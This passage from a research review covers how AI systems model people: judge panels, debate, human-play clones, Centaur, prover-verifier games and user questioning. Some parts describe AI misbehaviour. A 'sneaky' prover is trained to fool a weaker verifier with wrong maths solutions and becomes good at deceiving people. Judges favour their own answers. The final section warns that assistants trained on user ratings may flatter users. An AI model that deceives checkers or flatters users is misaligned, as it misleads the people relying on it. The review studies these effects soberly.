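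Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges in their study of 507 people. When they grouped people's separate answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Most of this improvement came from the debates, since people judging individually were already right about 61% of the time afterwards. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

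Watching a debate didn't significantly improve the accuracy of panels of models. The researchers told some judges on each panel to hold a true belief about the topic and the others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting and from 50.5% to 53.8% with equal votes. Using seven copies didn't reliably help. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

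Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on seven-judge panels drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of Claude. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their minds in discussions that didn't require agreement.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
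| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave in more easily than those with the wrong answer. The reverse was true in the varied panels. The difference between uniform and varied panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. Each judge in the varied panels also had a different invented background, and these panels started out more accurate, so the variety of models may not have caused the difference. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with varied panels, which would have shown whether variety helps without discussion.

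Training debaters to persuade a varied jury could also reduce projection. A debater that skips a step may still convince a judge much like itself, but it would lose the votes of jurors who needed that step. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would work only if some jurors had trouble with the same things people do.

### Does the variety include real people?

Suppose five judges who all know what a repository is would rate a set of instructions between 80 and 95 for clarity, and a beginner who doesn't know would rate it 40. If the judges use their own ratings to predict the beginner's, any average of their predictions will be at least 80.

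Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how well a large panel represents the range of human opinion. They used the same kinds of questions as Kohli, but compared how the panel's votes were spread across the possible answers with how people's were. If people split 60%, 30% and 10%, an ideal panel would too. A random sample of people also misses the true split, by less as the sample grows, so the researchers could work out how many people would do as well as the panel:

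*equivalent number of people = average squared error of one person ÷ squared error of the panel*

On three datasets, the 32 models together were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding more similar models, however many, would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Choosing panel members for their differences works better than adding more members. In panels of five or seven models, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different errors. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and brought its votes closer to the spread of human answers. But they needed human answers to choose which models to swap.

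An agent's training partners can also fail to represent real people. Sriraman and colleagues found that giving each convention equal weight in training improved scores by up to 40% when some conventions were rare among the training partners. But they tested the agents with partners that followed every convention equally often, and they note that people's preferences may be very different from those of trained agents. An agent trained equally on ten conventions could still not know the one that everybody in a particular kitchen uses.

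Developers could use the same approach for assistants by training them with simulated users who range from novice to expert, as KnowSim's do. The Fictitious Co-Play results are somewhat encouraging, since practice with less skilled partners helped most. An assistant that gives everyone the same full answer would do badly with some of these users, so it would have to look for signs of what each one knows. But if one model plays all the users, even its "novices" may know more than real novices do.

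To predict human choices, developers could average several models' answers. This should reduce errors specific to one model. But GPT-4o and the other capable models in the gambling study all expected people to be more rational than they are, and averaging would keep that shared error.

| Area | Remedy | Transfer verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human choice | Averaging several models' predictions | Untested |
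| Language-model judges | Panels from different model families | Shown for bias towards a judge's own answers; fails to beat the best single judge in Kohli's tests |
| Self-play partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Shown with people in the original Overcooked, but weak in OvercookedV2 |
| Self-play partners | ConventionPlay | Shown with artificial partners, untested with people |
| Debaters and critics | Training debaters on a varied jury | Argued only |
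| Assistants | Training with simulated users of varied knowledge | Argued only |

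## Remedies that bring in the actual other person

Varied partners and judges help only if some of them resemble the person an AI system will meet. Developers can instead give the system evidence about that person, or people like them, by training it on records of what people did, having it practise on a less capable reader, or letting it ask questions during the conversation.

Better evidence isn't enough if the system gives it too little weight. In the earlier example, the beginner's true rating was 40, but even perfect evidence would lower the programmer's prediction only from 67.5 to 65. The programmer's own rating would still have half the weight.

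### Partners cloned from human play

Researchers can build a practice partner that plays as people do by training a network on recorded human games to predict each player's next move, a method called behavioural cloning. Carroll and colleagues used such a clone to train the Overcooked agent that generally did better with people than self-play agents did.

A clone learns only from positions that people reached. If it makes a mistake, it may enter a position that few people have been in and then make a worse mistake. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) found this problem in Hanabi with clones trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online platform. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%.

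The researchers then trained the clones further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices:

*training loss = (1 − λ) × loss from the game + λ × distance from the clone's choices*

The higher λ is, the closer the agent stays to human play and the less weight it gives to winning. The improved clones were more robust, scoring zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. However, the two-player versions predicted only 63% of people's moves in unseen games, down from 66% and 71% for the original clones.

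These improved clones stand in for people in the researchers' benchmark, AH2AC2. Entrants can train their agents on 1,858 of the two-player games, and the agents then play 1,000 test games with the clones.

| Method | Human games used in training | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
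| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Agent trained with a clone | Full collection | 22.59 |

With the small set of games, no method that used human data beat Off-Belief Learning, which used none. With the full collection, an agent trained with a clone came close to the 22.76 that the stand-ins score with each other. But this agent had an advantage in the test because it learned from the same games as the stand-ins.

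The clones also leave out much of how people play. All the games come from players who use the H-group conventions, though they mix and adapt them. Every two-player game released to entrants scored at least 13 points, so there is little evidence of how people play when a game goes badly. The players also had human partners, and they may behave differently with an AI partner whose hints make no sense to them. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the clones with live players.

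### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can do something similar for predictions of human choice. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. This training makes the model's own response to a gamble more like a person's, so a high *w* does less harm.

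In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models. Its developers also reported good predictions when they changed an experiment's story or structure, and in some new kinds of task. Critics doubt that it understands the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions with an order to choose a particular option, and Centaur often still gave answers that fitted the original task. It may have relied on patterns in the earlier choices, which would help in familiar experiments but not with a new decision.

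In BehaviorBench, general-purpose models predicted the average person better than models trained on behavioural data. The models also differed in other ways, so training on human choices may still help, but it doesn't guarantee better predictions than a strong general model.

### Correcting a judge with human ratings

A developer who uses a language-model judge can ask people to rate a random sample of the same answers, then subtract the judge's average error from its other scores:

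*corrected average = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average on the sample − people's average on the sample)*

Statisticians have developed this idea into a method called prediction-powered inference, which also calculates how uncertain the corrected average is. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the corrected average more uncertain.

Subtracting the same correction from every score won't remove self-preference, however. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 82 and a rival's answers 78. Compared with people's ratings, it overrates its own answers by 10 points and the rival's by 4. Subtracting the average error of 7 from both gives 75 and 71, so the judge still wins by 4 points. Separate corrections give 72 and 74, and the rival wins. The developer therefore needs enough human ratings for each model being compared.

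Checking only whether the judge and people rank answers similarly could miss this problem. A judge might agree with people on the order of its own answers and on the order of the rival's, but still add a few points to all of its own.

Human ratings also have biases. If raters reward length, a judge well calibrated to their ratings will too. That suits a developer who wants to predict ratings, but not one who wants to know which explanation teaches people the most.

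### Writing for a weaker reader

A model could learn to explain its answers from people's feedback, but collecting that feedback is slow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a much weaker model as the reader. In most of the experiments, a strong model called the prover solved school maths problems, and a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth as much computing power judged whether each solution was correct.

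The researchers trained the two models in turn, starting by teaching the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. They used the wrong solutions to train the next verifier, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

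OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. One sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, did everything else correctly, and reached 75. After five rounds of training, the helpful solution first stated that Aliya is 3 and then worked out each person's age in turn.

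Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models. After prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before reinforcement learning.

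The method achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the final accuracy as 60% for the method and 80% for training on correctness alone.

The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. With a verifier of equal size, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard for people to check. Training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. An equally capable verifier may also accept solutions that skip steps people need.

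This is the best evidence so far that practising on a weaker model can make explanations clearer to people. But it comes from one kind of problem, and the method needs problems with known answers. Training also produced a model that is good at deceiving people, with sneaky solutions that became harder for them to catch over the rounds, although the researchers describe this part as a pilot study with possible flaws.

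### Does clarity have to cost accuracy?

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution for a weaker verifier without changing the answer. On school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3%.

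Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations clearer. Their measure of faithfulness checks only that the answer stays the same, so a translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a neater argument. That may be fine for a reader who wants to check the answer, but not for one who wants to know how the solver reached it.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that some trade-off between earning reward and staying close to human language is unavoidable. They proved that when training rewards only correct answers, a model can move any distance from human language without losing reward. They also proved that any limit on this distance, which they call language drift, limits the reward the model can reach.

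The second proof shows less about clear writing than it seems to, because its measure of drift covers answers as well as wording. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that wrote ordinary English but never made a mistake would count as infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people can't solve a problem, a model that follows people's usual reasoning but gets the right answer must be using words differently. This is plausible for very hard problems, but the proof doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by requiring clear explanations of easier ones.

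In their experiments, separate training runs that started from the same model and data also produced different ways of writing. These differences resemble the private conventions of self-play agents and could make one model's reasoning hard for another to follow.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much the reasoning of 12 open models helped weaker models. They showed two small models increasingly long portions of the reasoning and asked them to finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, and the overall correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39. A strong model can evidently write reasoning that a weaker one can use, even if many don't.

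### Asking the user

An assistant can also learn about the user by asking questions during a conversation. Training that scores each answer separately discourages this, since a question is useful only once the user replies. CollabLLM, a training method that Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, instead simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards responses that lead to a better result. In a study with 201 people, it raised participants' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. However, its simulated users are language models, which may show more knowledge than real users have.

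Assistants could also keep a record of what the user knows. Tutoring software has long estimated students' skills from their answers to set exercises, a method called knowledge tracing. In open conversation, an assistant could ask whether the user knows a concept and, if not, ask about the simpler ideas it builds on. *KNOWSIM* uses a similar record for its simulated users, but Lee and colleagues say estimating a real person's starting knowledge from conversation remains difficult.

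Once an assistant has an estimate, it still has to use it. *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation* (2025) describes a system that chooses content from a map of concepts arranged by difficulty and adjusts its style separately. Separating the two makes sense because a user may understand an idea without knowing its technical name.

The KnowSim researchers also compared three ways of delivering information to real people:

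- **Adaptive:** the assistant estimates the user's level again after every message. It gives a novice one concept in three or four sentences, and treats the user as a novice when in doubt.
- **Comprehensive:** it gives a full explanation of up to ten sentences and adds related ideas, whatever the user's level.
- **Socratic:** it mostly asks questions that require reasoning, in two or three short sentences, and never gives the full answer.

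The best strategy depended on the user's level. KnowSim correctly predicted which strategies people did better with or preferred in 13 of 17 clear comparisons in maths and 16 of 20 for specialist questions. Lee and colleagues do not report each strategy's scores with people, so the comparison supports adapting to the user but does not show how much the adaptive instructions helped.

Questions may also help novices least. Ion, Asthana and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive questioning worked better with simulated students who had more expertise. Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues (2026) studied real students, whose reflections suggested that Socratic questioning helped them think, especially if they were already fully engaged. Someone who lacks the basics may need an explanation before a question can help.

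### Learning from what experts do

Experts often leave out steps that feel obvious to them, so asking them to explain their methods may not reveal everything a novice needs. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-4o study what expert maths tutors did. The model read 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's response to a child's mistake, and wrote a list of steps for choosing a response.

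The researchers then asked 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring to respond to similar mistakes, such as a child answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far their average scores fell below those of experts' responses.

| Guidance given to the novices | Gap from experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
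| Steps drawn from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from the conversations | −0.09 |

The steps drawn from conversations scored 0.52 points higher than those from interviews, but about four-fifths of that difference came from the scores for caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Under GPT-4o's list, tutors were to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of responses opened with a phrase such as "Good try".

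GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the responses, so it may have favoured responses that followed its own advice. A different model, Grok, gave similar results, and eight experienced tutors' ratings of a sample of responses correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether children learned more from the responses. The model had evidence about how experts respond, but none about what the novices using its guidance didn't understand. The study is therefore better evidence that models can describe expert habits than that they can adapt an explanation to a particular person.

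### Where evidence about people helps

| Area | Remedy | Transfer verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human choice | Training on recorded choices | Shown for experiments similar to those in training |
| Language-model judges | Correcting scores with human ratings, separately for each model | Argued only |
| Self-play partners | Training with clones of human play | Shown with people in Overcooked; in Hanabi, fails to beat Off-Belief Learning when data is scarce |
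| Debaters and critics | Prover-verifier training | Shown for maths solutions that people check, untested in debates |
| Assistants | Asking questions and tracking the user's knowledge | Argued only |

CollabLLM's results don't change the verdict for assistants, because greater satisfaction doesn't show that an assistant judged people's knowledge more accurately.

### Costs, privacy and flattery

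Human evidence is expensive, and developers have to keep renewing it. The Hanabi results suggest that a small set of games may not be enough, and human ratings that correct one judge may not correct its successor. Developers can save money by collecting ratings only where several models disagree, but they would miss the mistakes all the models share.

The evidence may also come from the wrong people. Ratings from doctors won't show what confuses patients, and an average for all patients will be wrong for a patient who is a retired nurse. Asking her directly would solve this, but a record of her answers could reveal her illness, education and occupation. An assistant could delete the record after each conversation, but it would then have to ask the same questions next time. If it keeps the record, she needs a way to see and correct it, since a wrong entry could distort every later explanation.

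A system that learns what people like may also start telling them what they want to hear. In KnowSim's maths sessions, people who rated their conversations more highly tended to learn less (correlation −0.27). An assistant trained on those ratings could become more pleasant and teach less.

Evidence about a person includes their opinions and the gaps in their knowledge. An assistant needs to know about the gaps to choose its explanation, but the person's opinions shouldn't change its answer to a factual question. Developers could test this with two users who have the same knowledge but opposite opinions. The assistant might reasonably address different objections for each user, but if it also reaches different conclusions, it is flattering them.
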